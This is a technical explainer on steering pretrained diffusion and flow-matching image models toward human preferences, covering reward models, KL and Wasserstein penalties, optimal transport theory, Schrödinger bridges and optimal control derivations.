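# Steering Diffusion Models as Optimal Transport: Shifting a Pretrained Distribution toward Preferences with Limited Distortion

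## What does it mean to steer a pretrained diffusion model?

Diffusion models are neural networks that generate images, video, molecules and other data by starting from random noise and removing it gradually. Flow-matching models, which are closely related, move each noise sample along a smooth path to a finished sample. Both are trained only to produce samples that resemble the training data. Users usually also want images that match the prompt, look good or avoid harmful content, and the original training objective does not reward any of this.

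Steering means shifting the output of an already trained model (the base model) toward such a preference. An engineer can fine-tune the network's weights, or leave them unchanged and add a correction at each sampling step. Either way, the correction, called the control, changes where samples end up. The aim is to make samples score higher on the preference while keeping the overall output close to the base model's. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, is relevant because a generative model already moves a noise distribution onto a data distribution, and steering changes the target distribution.

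### From noise to samples

Let X_1 be a training image, written as a long list of numbers, and let X_0 be a list of the same length filled with independent Gaussian noise. The standard way to blend them is the linear interpolant:

X_t = (1 − t)X_0 + tX_1

Generation runs from t = 0, pure noise, to t = 1, a finished sample. Going from t = 1 to t = 0 gradually turns the image into noise, a process known in the literature as "forward noising". Many papers use the opposite convention, with data at t = 0. Noising is often described by a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which at every instant shrinks the image slightly and adds a little fresh noise. At any fixed time the result is again a scaled image plus Gaussian noise, so the two descriptions differ mainly in their schedule.

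Write ρ_t for the probability density of X_t. The score is the gradient of its logarithm, ∇log ρ_t(x): the direction in which a small change to the noisy image x raises its log-density fastest. Nobody can compute this density for real images, but the score is learnable anyway, thanks to a formula known as Tweedie's identity. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, proves it for general Gaussian noising, and for the linear interpolant it becomes

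∇log ρ_t(x) = −E[X_0 | X_t = x] / (1 − t).

The score is therefore, up to a factor, the best guess at the noise in x. Engineers can train a network to make that guess by ordinary regression. They sample noise, add it to an image, and penalise the squared error of the network's prediction of that noise.

To generate, one can follow an ordinary differential equation (ODE), dX_t/dt = v_t(X_t), with velocity

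v_t(x) = E[X_1 − X_0 | X_t = x].

This is the probability-flow ODE. Its only randomness is the starting draw, and if that draw is Gaussian noise, the samples have density ρ_t at every time t. Flow-matching models learn the ODE's velocity v_t directly. Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* that training fits a network by least squares to the velocity along interpolated paths. For the linear interpolant, the target for each pair (X_0, X_1) is X_1 − X_0. A diffusion model's score, ∇log ρ_t(x), gives the same velocity through the formula v_t(x) = [x + (1 − t)∇log ρ_t(x)] / t.

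The other route is the reverse SDE, which keeps injecting noise on the way:

dX_t = [v_t(X_t) + ½g_t²∇log ρ_t(X_t)] dt + g_t dB_t

Here B_t is Brownian motion (continuous random jitter) and g_t sets its strength. The jitter spreads the samples out, and the extra score term pulls them back toward denser regions just enough to keep the density at each time unchanged. Setting g_t to zero gives back the ODE. The two samplers therefore produce the same distribution at each time but different distributions over paths, and Lu warns against swapping one for the other when the quantity of interest depends on paths. This matters for steering because some penalties on a control are summed along the whole path.

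All of this holds for an exact score. A trained network has errors, and a computer takes steps of finite size, so the model's output differs somewhat from the data. From here on, ρ_1 means the base distribution, which is the distribution of the pretrained model's actual outputs, so staying close to ρ_1 is a different goal from staying close to real photographs.

In a toy example, each sample is a single number and the base distribution is N(0,1), the standard normal. Noise and data then have the same distribution, X_t has variance (1 − t)² + t², and the velocity is (2t − 1)x / [(1 − t)² + t²]. Points drift toward zero until t = ½, when the variance has fallen to ½. They then spread out again, and each ends exactly where it started. This flow is useless as a generator, but it makes the effect of any control added later easy to isolate.

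### From human comparisons to a reward

Steering needs a number to push on. People are poor at giving an image an absolute score but fairly good at saying which of two they prefer, so the usual data consist of pairs: two images x and x′ for the same prompt, and a human choice. The Bradley-Terry model connects those choices to a reward function r, with the prompt left out of the notation:

P(x preferred to x′) = exp r(x) / [exp r(x) + exp r(x′)]

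When two images have equal reward, people are equally likely to choose either one. When the gap is 1, they choose the image with the higher reward about 73% of the time. Developers fit r by maximising the probability of the choices people made. The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding a constant to r doesn't change these probabilities.

Three reward models from 2023 are typical. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses rankings by trained annotators. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) trains PickScore on choices collected through its own web app, where people generated images from their own prompts and picked the one they liked. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) trains HPSv2 on a dataset that 57 hired contractors built and checked; a successor, *HPSv3*, appeared in 2025. All three models are made by fine-tuning CLIP or BLIP,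 networks that already relate images to text, on the comparisons.

| Reward model | Starting network | Human comparisons | Accuracy on its own test set | Human accuracy on a comparable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 136,892 | 65.1% | 65.3% (annotators agreeing with each other) |
| PickScore | CLIP | 583,747 | 70.5% | 68.0% (experts predicting the user's choice) |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,090 | 83.3% | 78.1% (one annotator predicting another) |

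The test sets behind these accuracies differ too much for the scores to show steady progress. HPSv2 scores 83.3% on a test set that mixes images from nine generators of very uneven quality with some real photographs. Wu and colleagues report 65.7% for the same model on ImageReward's test set, where every image comes from Stable Diffusion. Their annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing two versions of Stable Diffusion. Steering a single model means choosing among images of broadly similar quality, so the 65.7% accuracy is probably the better guide to how reliable these rewards are for steering.

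PickScore is also biased. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that it often ranks the prettier image above the one that CLIP scores higher, sometimes even when the prettier image is less faithful to the prompt.

### Why maximising the reward alone fails

Choosing the output distribution q only to maximize the average reward, E_q[r], creates two problems, only one of which is caused by the reward model.

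The average reward contains no term for variety. If one image scores highest for a prompt, the optimal q produces that image every time, even if the reward matches human taste perfectly. Real training moves toward this extreme without reaching it. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes both mode collapse, in which many different noise draws lead to nearly the same picture, and drift away from the pretrained model.

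In the toy case, let r(x) = x, so that larger numbers are better. Reward maximisation then has no solution, because shifting any distribution q one unit to the right raises its expected reward by one.

The other problem is that a learned reward r only approximates human preference, so strong optimisation favours images that r scores too highly. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator on several rewards, individually and in combination. Training on HPSv2 produced over-saturated colours. Every reward they tried also failed to prevent structural errors, such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head.

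Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, which generates images piece by piece and is not a diffusion model, so their training runs are only indirect evidence here. Their second test applies more directly because it involves only the reward models. They collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing visible artifacts. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, barely above chance. The figure was 68% for ImageReward, with ties counted as half, and only 42% for a widely used aesthetics predictor. The set is small and was built for this purpose, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, a reward that doesn't reliably score sound hands above broken ones gives no protection against broken hands, whatever kind of generator someone trains on it. Combining two rewards helped only partly.

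### The common problem, and the choice it leaves open

The usual remedy is to charge for leaving the base distribution. Nearly all the methods in this field are attempts, exact or approximate, at one problem: choose the output distribution q that maximises

λE_q[r] − D(q, ρ_1).

D measures how far q is from the base distribution, and the reward scale λ sets how much the reward counts relative to D. At λ = 0 the solution is the base model. As λ grows, the penalty matters less and the failures above return. (Many papers put the coefficient on D instead, where it equals 1/λ.) *GRPO-Guard* (2025), a study of over-optimisation in flow-matching models, notes that a heavy penalty reduces drift but can also slow improvement in the quality people actually want.

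Most work takes D to be the KL divergence, the expected log-ratio of the two densities:

KL(q‖ρ_1) = E_q[log(q(x)/ρ_1(x))]

Suppose a base model draws a cat half the time and a dog half the time, and the steered model draws cats 75% of the time and dogs 25%. The KL divergence of the steered model from the base model is 0.75·log(1.5) + 0.25·log(0.5), about 0.13. If the steered model drew only cats, the divergence would be log 2, about 0.69. It would be infinite if the steered model drew a fox even once in a thousand samples, because the base model never draws one. KL is also asymmetric, and swapping the two distributions in the 75% case gives about 0.14.

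The alternative is to measure how far samples have to move. Suppose one distribution has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and another has half at 1 and half at 2. The map T(x) = x + 1 turns samples of the first into samples of the second, so the second is the *pushforward* of the first under T. A *coupling* is more general. It is a joint distribution that has the two given distributions as its marginals and specifies how much mass goes from each starting point to each end point. One coupling sends the mass at 0 to 1 and the mass at 1 to 2, with a mean squared displacement of 1. Another leaves the mass at 1 in place and sends the mass at 0 to 2, for a mean of (4 + 0)/2 = 2. The Wasserstein distance W2 is the square root of the smallest mean squared displacement that any coupling achieves, so here W2 = 1.

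For this same pair, KL is infinite because the second distribution has mass at 2 and the first has none. Lu gives the simplest example, in which two point masses a tiny distance ε apart have W2 equal to ε and infinite KL. KL can also be small when W2 is large. If a distribution has half its mass at 0 and half at 100, and the weights change to 25% and 75%, KL is 0.13, the same as with the cats and dogs, because it depends on the weights and not on the distance between the points. But W2 is 50, because a quarter of the mass has to travel 100 units.

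The toy case with base N(0,1) and r(x) = x shows what this means for steering. Compare two ways of reaching an average reward of 2:

| Output distribution | Average reward | KL from base | Squared W2 from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(2,1), the whole base shifted by 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Every sample equal to 2 | 2 | infinite | 5 |

The reward is the same in both rows. KL rules out complete collapse at any λ, whereas squared W2 is only one unit larger for complete collapse than for the plain shift.

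Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) stress in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* that there is no canonical choice of D, the measure of closeness between distributions, and that the choice changes both the steered distribution and which algorithms can sample from it. Roughly, a KL penalty leads to reweighting what the base model already produces, while a transport penalty leads to moving each sample toward higher reward. Most disagreements between steering methods start from the choice of D.

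The choice between KL and W2 also affects whether steered samples still look real. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels is a list of 786,432 numbers, and almost every such list looks like static. Recognisable images lie near a thin, lower-dimensional region of that space called the data manifold. If the manifold were a circle drawn on a sheet of paper, the average of two opposite points would be the centre, which is far from any sample. If a base distribution lay exactly on the circle, a finite KL would force the steered distribution to stay on it too, while W2 would give only a small penalty for a small step off it. Real models put a little probability everywhere, so KL heavily penalises leaving the manifold but does not rule it out. The N(0,1) example cannot show this because its samples can fall anywhere on the line, so there is no lower-dimensional region to leave.

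## Is reverse diffusion an optimal transport map?

Reverse diffusion pairs each noise sample with an image, and this pairing is an optimal transport map in some special cases but not in general. The paths that points take from noise to image are almost never optimal.

### A map from the ODE, a coupling from the SDE

Take the linear interpolant X_t = (1 − t)X_0 + tX_1 and any smooth function f of position. Each X_t moves at the constant velocity X_1 − X_0, so the average of f changes at the rate

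d/dt E[f(X_t)] = E[∇f(X_t)·(X_1 − X_0)] = E[∇f(X_t)·v_t(X_t)].

The second equality averages X_1 − X_0 over all the pairs that pass through the same point at time t, and that average is the velocity v_t by definition. In terms of densities, the identity becomes the *continuity equation*:

∂ρ_t/∂t + ∇·(ρ_t v_t) = 0

Here ρ_t v_t is the flow of probability past a point, and its divergence, ∇·(ρ_t v_t), is how much outflow exceeds inflow there. Probability is never created or destroyed, so density rises only where more flows in than out.

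If points start as Gaussian noise and follow the probability-flow ODE, their density satisfies the same continuity equation as ρ_t, with the same starting density. If the velocity is smooth enough for the solution to be unique, their density is therefore ρ_t at every time t. The ODE carries each noise draw x to a single point T(x) at t = 1, so T is a map, and it pushes N(0, I) forward to the base distribution ρ_1.

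The reverse SDE keeps the same densities because the effects of its two extra terms cancel. The injected noise, of strength g_t, changes the density at the rate ½g_t²Δρ_t, where Δ is the sum of second derivatives. The score term contributes −½g_t²∇·(ρ_t∇log ρ_t), which equals −½g_t²Δρ_t because ρ_t∇log ρ_t = ∇ρ_t. But two runs from the same initial noise end at different images, so the SDE defines only a coupling between noise and images rather than a map.

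In the toy case with base distribution N(0,1), the ODE's map is the identity. If the SDE runs with g_t = 1 throughout, the start and end points have a correlation of only exp(−π/4), about 0.46, and the mean squared displacement is 1.09.

### Monge, Kantorovich, and Benamou and Brenier

*Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) traces the transport problem to Gaspard Monge in the eighteenth century. In its modern squared-distance form, Monge's problem is to find, among all maps T that push a distribution μ forward to a distribution ν, the one that minimises

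E‖T(X) − X‖², where X has distribution μ.

A transport map from μ to ν may not exist. If μ puts all its mass at 0 and ν puts half at −1 and half at 1, the mass at 0 would have to split, which a map can't do. Leonid Kantorovich relaxed the problem by minimising over couplings, which can split mass. At least one coupling always exists, since μ and ν can be paired independently. The minimum is the squared Wasserstein distance W2².

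For generative models, the relaxed problem still has a map as its solution. By Brenier's theorem, the best coupling between distributions with finite variance is a map whenever the starting distribution has a density (Mirafzali and Marinescu, *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, 2026). The coupling then sends all the mass at a point to a single destination (*The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching*, 2026). Gaussian noise has a density, so an optimal map from noise to images exists. By the same theorem, this map has the form T = ∇φ for some convex function φ.

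A smooth map T is therefore optimal exactly when its Jacobian, the matrix of its first derivatives, is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues at any point. For example, rotating the plane by 30 degrees maps a standard Gaussian to itself, but the rotation is not optimal because its Jacobian is not symmetric. The identity map gives the same distribution without moving any points.

Jean-David Benamou and Yann Brenier put the problem in motion in 2000. They minimised

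∫₀¹ E‖v_t(X_t)‖² dt

over all densities and velocities that satisfy the continuity equation and have the right distributions at the two ends. The integral is twice the average kinetic energy of a unit of mass, and its minimum is again W2². A point that travels from a to b in unit time contributes at least ‖b − a‖², and it contributes exactly that amount only if it moves in a straight line at constant speed. The optimal motion is therefore X_t = (1 − t)X_0 + tT(X_0), with T the optimal map.

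That looks like the interpolant used in training, except that T(X_0) replaces the random image X_1. The difference is hard to remove in practice because constructing the optimal motion requires the optimal map, and, as *Deep operator learning for efficient sampling from invariant measures* (2026) points out, the available training data are unpaired samples from the two distributions.

For Gaussian noise independent of the data, the diffusion velocity uses the least energy of any velocity that produces the same densities ρ_t. But Hertrich, Chambolle and Delon (2025) stress in *On the Relation between Rectified Flows and Optimal Transport* that Benamou and Brenier also optimise over the densities themselves, which a diffusion model's schedule fixes in advance. In the toy case, the flow solves Monge's problem but not Benamou and Brenier's, because moving toward zero and back uses energy 2 −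 π/2, about 0.43, while standing still would use none.

### Where the diffusion map is optimal

In one dimension, T is always an optimal transport map, provided that the ODE has a unique solution through each point. Paths then can't meet, so T preserves the order of the points. T is therefore an increasing function, which makes it the derivative of a convex function and hence optimal by Brenier's theorem.

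The other standard case is a Gaussian base distribution N(m, C), with mean m and covariance matrix C. Along the eigenvectors of C the coordinates are independent, so it is enough to follow one of them. Suppose that it has mean zero and variance c. At time t its variance is

σ_t² = (1 − t)² + ct²,

and the velocity formula reduces to v_t(x) = (σ_t′/σ_t)x, where σ_t′ is the time derivative of σ_t. The position therefore grows and shrinks in proportion to σ_t, which starts at 1 and ends at √c. A non-zero mean adds tm to the path. Putting the coordinates back together gives

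T(x) = m + C^{1/2}x.

The Jacobian C^{1/2} is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so T is the optimal map. Its transport cost is ‖m‖² plus the sum of (√c_i − 1)² over the eigenvalues c_i of C.

Suppose the mean is zero and the variances are 9 and ¼. A noise sample at (1, 1) ends at (3, 0.5). Halfway through, it is at about (1.58, 0.56), but the optimal straight path would put it at (2, 0.75). Hertrich and colleagues prove the same result for any two Gaussians whose covariance matrices share eigenvectors, and note that it fails without that condition. The condition always holds when one of the Gaussians is standard Gaussian noise.

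### The conjecture that it is always optimal

The Gaussian result led Khrulkov, Ryzhakov and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport*, to hypothesize that the map is optimal, perhaps approximately, for arbitrary data distributions or at least a very large class of them. They studied the map from data to noise and used an older noise schedule, but neither choice matters here. The inverse of an optimal map is also optimal. Dividing X_t by the coefficient of the image leaves the image plus Gaussian noise, so the schedule sets only how quickly the noise level changes and doesn't change the map. *Smooth transport map via diffusion process* (2024) proves an equality of this kind for two standard constructions, the Föllmer and Langevin maps.

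Over an infinitesimal time step, the ODE moves one density to the next by optimal transport, which gave some reason to expect the full map to be optimal. But a composition of optimal maps need not be optimal, because each has a symmetric Jacobian and the product of symmetric matrices is usually not symmetric. Khrulkov and colleagues acknowledged this gap and tested optimality numerically.

They built 100 random densities in each of 2, 3 and 7 dimensions, computed the noised densities numerically, drew sample points and moved them along the ODE. Then they compared the transport cost of the ODE's pairing with the lowest transport cost of any pairing of the same points. The ODE's cost exceeded the minimum by a relative difference of at most 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. They found the same agreement for 500 real images in each of three animal categories.

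This is weaker evidence than the fourteen digits suggest, because a map can fail to be optimal and still pair a finite set of points optimally. For example, rotating the plane by one degree is not an optimal map, but if the points are evenly spaced around a circle, no other pairing is better until there are more than 180 of them. Five hundred images in a space of 196,608 dimensions are very far apart, and Khrulkov and colleagues themselves did not find the agreement on images surprising.

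### Why the conjecture fails

Before the conjecture appeared, Tanana (2017), in *Comparison of transport map generated by heat flow interpolation*, showed that a wider family of maps, which Young-Heon Kim and Emanuel Milman built from heat flow, differs in general from the optimal ones. Lavenant and Santambrogio (2022), in *The Flow Map of the Fokker-Planck Equation Does Not Provide Optimal Transport*, then addressed the conjecture directly.

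Let μ_0 be the data distribution, μ_s that distribution after noising for time s, and S the ODE's map from μ_0 to the Gaussian. Suppose the conjecture holds for μ_s at every s ≥ 0. Then the map from the Gaussian back to μ_s is always optimal, so its Jacobian is symmetric for every s. Lavenant and Santambrogio differentiate this symmetry condition at s = 0. Since a product of two symmetric matrices is symmetric only if they commute (AB = BA), they find that the matrix of second derivatives of log μ_0 must commute with the Jacobian of S at every point.

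If S is optimal, it has the form ∇u for a convex u, and conservation of mass then determines the data density:

log μ_0 = log det D²u − ½‖∇u‖² + constant.

D²u is the matrix of second derivatives of u, and also the Jacobian of S. It must now commute with the matrix of second derivatives of the right-hand side, which contains fourth derivatives of u. There is no obvious reason for these two matrices to commute.

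To break the requirement, they take u(x) = ½‖x‖² + εφ(x), where ε is small and φ(x) = x_1x_2 + x_1⁴ near the origin. To leading order, the question is then whether two matrices commute at the origin:

D²φ = [0 1; 1 0] and D²Δφ = [24 0; 0 0].

Multiplying the two matrices in one order puts the 24 in the top right corner, and the other order puts it in the bottom left. They don't commute, so the conjecture fails for at least one μ_s, though the argument doesn't show which. All these densities are smooth and log-concave (they have a single hump and thin tails), so the failure doesn't depend on unusual data. The requirement holds for Gaussian data, for data with radial symmetry, and when the optimal map acts on each coordinate separately.

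Khrulkov and colleagues replied, in the published version of their paper, that their test gave machine-precision agreement on this counterexample too, and that the two maps differ only at a single point. The second claim can't be right, because if the Jacobian of a smooth map is not symmetric at one point, it is also not symmetric in a neighbourhood of that point. The test result is hard to interpret, since a finite sample can miss a slight swirl in the map and the proof does not identify which μ_s to sample. *Efficiently Access Diffusion Fisher* (2025) later proposed checking whether the function whose gradient is the map is convex, but this assumes that such a function exists, which is the point in dispute.

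It is still plausible that the map is close to optimal. Lavenant and Santambrogio accept that the numerical evidence supports this, and they leave the size of the gap as an open problem. Neither paper bounds the gap for anything like a distribution of photographs.

### Straight paths are not necessarily optimal paths

Diffusion paths bend because training pairs noise with images at random. The straight lines joining each pair cross one another, and the model learns the average velocity at each crossing, so the ODE follows a curve. To straighten the curves, *rectified flow* runs the ODE to pair each noise draw with its output, then trains a new velocity model on the straight lines joining these pairs. The developer can repeat both steps with the new model.

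This process never raises the transport cost. In the toy case, independent pairs have a mean squared displacement of 2. Averaging the velocities where paths cross reduces the cost to the flow's 0.43, and replacing each curved path with the straight line between its ends reduces it to 0. Neither step can raise the cost in other cases, because the squared length of an average vector is at most the average squared length. *Rectified Flow* (Liu, 2022) extends the result to every convex cost. Straight paths also save computation, because a solver can follow a straight path at constant speed in a single step.

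Whether the map is optimal is a separate question. Hertrich and colleagues put half of the starting mass in a small disc around (−2, 1) and half in one around (2, −1). The target discs are around (−2, −1) and (2, 1).

| Pairing | Distance each point moves | Mean squared displacement | Does rectification change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 2 | 4 | No |
| Horizontal | 4 | 16 | No |

Both pairings have straight paths that never cross, so further training changes neither. Liu proposed requiring the velocity to be a gradient, as it is in Benamou and Brenier's solution, and argued that this would make any straight flow optimal. Both pairings in the table also meet this requirement. Hertrich and colleagues show that Liu's claim needs an extra assumption, that the moving points spread over the whole space at all times, and construct a similar counterexample that starts from standard Gaussian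 noise.

A small training loss doesn't guarantee that the map is optimal either. If a coupling sends each standard normal draw x to −x, every path is straight. With a very slight blur added, the loss can be arbitrarily small while the mean squared displacement stays close to 4, even though the points barely need to move. These couplings are artificial, and Hertrich and colleagues do not know which solution rectification reaches when it starts from independent pairs, as it does in practice. Their examples therefore rule out a guarantee but provide little evidence about typical behaviour. Optimality may not matter much for image quality, since *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) cautions that a lower transport cost doesn't always improve performance.

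### The problem with noise: Schrödinger bridges

Stochastic samplers need a version of optimal transport that allows for noise. The *Schrödinger bridge* is defined relative to a reference process, such as Brownian motion of strength g. Among all processes that start with distribution μ and end with distribution ν, it has the smallest path KL from the reference. *Foundations of Schrödinger Bridges for Generative Modeling* (Tang, 2026) presents this minimization as a principle that unifies diffusion and flow models.

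If two processes have the same jitter strength g and the same starting distribution, the path KL between them is

E ∫₀¹ ‖u_t‖² / (2g²) dt,

where u_t is the difference between their drifts and the average runs over the first process. (*Gradient Flows as Optimal Controlled Evolutions* (2025) gives a form that treats both directions of time alike.) For a Brownian reference, then, the bridge solves Benamou and Brenier's problem with jitter added, and as g goes to zero it approaches the optimal transport. In terms of the coupling π between start and end, it minimises

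E‖X_1 − X_0‖² + 2g² KL(π‖μ⊗ν),

where μ⊗ν is the independent coupling. Stronger jitter makes the end point depend less on the starting point.

For the toy case the four ways of getting from N(0,1) to N(0,1) compare as follows.

| Process | Jitter strength | Correlation of start and end | Mean squared displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability-flow ODE | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Schrödinger bridge, Brownian reference | 1 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
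| Reverse SDE | 1 | 0.46 | 1.09 |
| Independent pairing | – | 0 | 2 |

The reverse SDE has the same endpoint distributions and the same noise as the Schrödinger bridge, but it moves points further than necessary. Its designers set the path by choosing a noise schedule, whereas the bridge's path is the solution to an optimisation problem. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) draws the same contrast between the bridge and flow matching, where the path is also a modelling choice.

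Another problem is that ordinary noising may not end at an exact Gaussian, because it runs for a fixed time without any correction. *Solving Prior Distribution Mismatch in Diffusion Models via Optimal Transport* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, where the final noised state is about 0.068 times the image plus 0.998 times pure noise. A true bridge between data and Gaussian noise would need an additional drift to remove that trace of the image.

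However, the diffusion is a Schrödinger bridge relative to its own noising dynamics if noising runs so long that the final noise is exactly Gaussian and independent of the image. Such a schedule, called memoryless, also simplifies the cost of steering. The probability-flow ODE can't be a bridge relative to any process with jitter, because its paths have no jitter and its path KL from such a process is therefore infinite.

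### The base model as a reference

Steering replaces Brownian motion with the base model itself as the reference. If b_t is the base drift, the steered process is

dX_t = [b_t(X_t) + u_t(X_t)] dt + g_t dB_t,

and the cost is the energy of the control u_t alone. The cost is zero when the control is zero, however wasteful the base drift may be. In the toy case the flow's 0.43 doesn't count, because the base model would have moved the points that way anyway.

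If some control can reach an output distribution, the energy required for the change is the infimum of the energies of all controls that reach it. This definition doesn't require the base drift b_t to be optimal. With jitter, dividing the squared control by 2g_t² turns the energy into the path KL from the base model. Without jitter, the path KL is infinite for any control that changes the paths, but the energy remains finite and measures transport relative to the base drift. The energy required depends on that drift, so two base models with identical outputs can require different energies for the same change.

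## How does a control term shift the distribution at least cost?

The optimal control pushes each partially denoised sample toward states from which the base model is more likely to produce a high reward. When distortion is measured by the path KL, the divergence between the distributions of whole sampling trajectories, control theory gives an exact formula for this push. The resulting distribution can differ from the best one under a KL penalty on finished samples alone, because a control cannot change the distribution of the initial noise.

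### The reward tilt

If only the finished samples matter, the problem is to choose the output distribution q that maximises λE_q[r] − KL(q‖ρ_1). Let Z be the average of exp(λr(x)) under the base distribution, and define

q*(x) = ρ_1(x) exp(λr(x)) / Z.

Writing out the KL divergence shows that, for every q,

λE_q[r] − KL(q‖ρ_1) = log Z − KL(q‖q*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are equal. So q* is the unique best choice, and the best value is log Z. We call q* the *reward tilt*. It multiplies the base density of each sample by a factor that depends only on the reward, so two images with equal reward keep their relative frequency. If the base model draws cats and dogs equally often, and cats have reward 1 and dogs 0, then the tilt with λ = log 3 gives 75% cats and 25% dogs. In the toy case, with base N(0,1) and r(x) = x, the tilt is N(λ,1).

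Tang (2024), in *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control*, notes that Z must be finite. If the toy reward were x² instead of x, Z would be infinite for every λ of ½ or more, and no optimum would exist because widening the distribution would keep raising the objective.

As λ grows, the tilted distribution concentrates on the highest-reward samples the base model can produce. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this limit with dropping the KL penalty altogether. Without the penalty, the optimum can lie where the base distribution has no mass, and a learned reward is unreliable there.

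Even with a formula for q*, we still need a way to sample from it. If the reward is bounded, one option is rejection sampling, which draws from the base model and keeps each draw with probability proportional to exp(λr). Tang gives the average number of draws per kept sample as the maximum of exp(λr), divided by Z. Suppose one base image in a thousand has reward 1, the rest have reward 0, and λ = 10. About 96% of the kept images then have reward 1, but each kept image takes about 957 draws on average. The purpose of a control term is to sample from the same distribution in a single run.

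### The price of a control

Let σ_t be the strength of the noise in the reverse SDE (the g_t of the earlier formulas). The base drift is a_t(x) = v_t(x) + ½σ_t²∇log ρ_t(x). The formulas become simpler if the control is measured in units of the noise, so that the steered process is

dX_t = [a_t(X_t) + σ_t u_t(X_t)] dt + σ_t dB_t.

Consider one short step of length δ from a point x. The base model's next position is Gaussian with mean x + a_tδ and variance σ_t²δ in each coordinate. The control moves the mean by σ_tu_tδ and leaves the variance alone. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, which here comes to ½‖u_t‖²δ. The divergences of successive steps add up along the path. Both processes start from the same noise distribution, so the start adds nothing, and

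path KL = ½ E ∫₀¹ ‖u_t(X_t)‖² dt,

which is the earlier formula for path KL in the new units. It is a consequence of *Girsanov's theorem*, which gives the density of one diffusion's paths relative to another's.

An extra drift w corresponds to u = w/σ_t, so the same drift adds more KL when there is less noise. KL measures how easily an observer could tell the two processes apart, and the drift is easier to detect when there is less noise to hide it.

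The control problem is to maximise

λE[r(X_1)] − ½ E ∫₀¹ ‖u_t(X_t)‖² dt.

### The best push from each point

When sampling has reached the point x at time t, the value function V_t(x) is the highest achievable average of λr(X_1) minus the remaining control cost. At t = 1 no control cost remains, so V_1 = λr.

At earlier times, imagine applying some push u for a short time δ and then continuing optimally. The push costs ½‖u‖²δ. Meanwhile the value changes on average by

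[∂_tV_t + (a_t + σ_tu)·∇V_t + ½σ_t²ΔV_t] δ.

The last term is there because jitter averages V_t over a small neighbourhood. For the best u, the average change in value exactly pays for the push. This gives the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation*:

∂_tV_t + a_t·∇V_t + ½σ_t²ΔV_t + max_u [σ_tu·∇V_t − ½‖u‖²] = 0.

The maximum is at

u_t*(x) = σ_t∇V_t(x),

so the best control points in the direction in which the value rises fastest. Substituting it back turns the bracket into ½σ_t²‖∇V_t‖², which makes the equation nonlinear. The substitution h_t = exp V_t removes the nonlinear term:

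∂_th_t + a_t·∇h_t + ½σ_t²Δh_t = 0, with h_1 = exp(λr).

No control appears in this equation. It means that h_t(X_t) has no average tendency to rise or fall when the base model runs uncontrolled, so its present value equals the expected final value:

V_t(x) = log h_t(x) = log E[exp(λr(X_1)) | X_t = x].

The average is over the base model's own continuations from x, so in principle, knowing what the base model would do without a control is enough to find the best one. Tang proves that a smooth solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation is the value function if it doesn't grow too fast and gives a valid control. The proof assumes that such a solution exists.

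With λ = 1, the value of a half-finished image is the logarithm of the average exponential of its final reward, which can rank images differently than the average reward does. Suppose the base model always reaches reward 1 from one half-finished image. From another, it reaches reward 5 one time in ten and reward 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. The first image has value 1 and the second has value log(0.9 + 0.1e⁵), about 2.76. The second value is higher because the control still has time to make the rare outcome common. Forcing that outcome every time would require a path KL of log 10, about 2.3, and leave a net value of about 2.7.

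The same feature makes h_t hard to estimate by simulation. In this example, one run in ten supplies 94% of the average. *WTF?!* (Mammadov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this dominance of a few high-reward samples as a practical weakness of methods that aim at the reward tilt.

Uehara and colleagues warn against the shortcut of adding the reward gradient ∇r to the drift at every time. This gradient is based on the reward of the half-noised image itself, whereas the control should depend on the rewards of the finished images that may come from it. The two rewards agree only at t = 1.

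### The steered process as a reweighted base process

Over one short step, the optimal control multiplies the base model's probability density of moving from x to y by h_{t+δ}(y)/h_t(x). When these factors are multiplied along a whole path, every intermediate h cancels. For a given initial noise x_0, what remains is

P*(path | x_0) = P_base(path | x_0) · exp(λr(x_1)) / h_0(x_0).

This reweighting is *Doob's h-transform*. The control makes paths that end in high reward more frequent, but because it only reweights paths, it never creates one that the base model could not have taken.

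Tang proves the formula by showing that, for each x_0, the KL divergence between the formula's two sides is zero. For any other control, the objective equals V_0(x_0) minus the KL divergence of that control's path distribution from P*. This is the same identity used to derive the reward tilt, applied to paths, with h_0(x_0) replacing Z.

### Why the control can miss the reward tilt

Z is one number for the whole distribution, while h_0(x_0) can differ from one noise draw to the next. Averaging the steered process over the initial noise gives the output density

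ρ_1(x_1) exp(λr(x_1)) · E[1/h_0(X_0) | X_1 = x_1].

The first part is the reward tilt, up to a constant. The last factor discounts images that tend to come from promising noise. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting distortion the initial value function bias. According to the paper, language models do not have this problem because their outputs do not depend on an initial noise variable.

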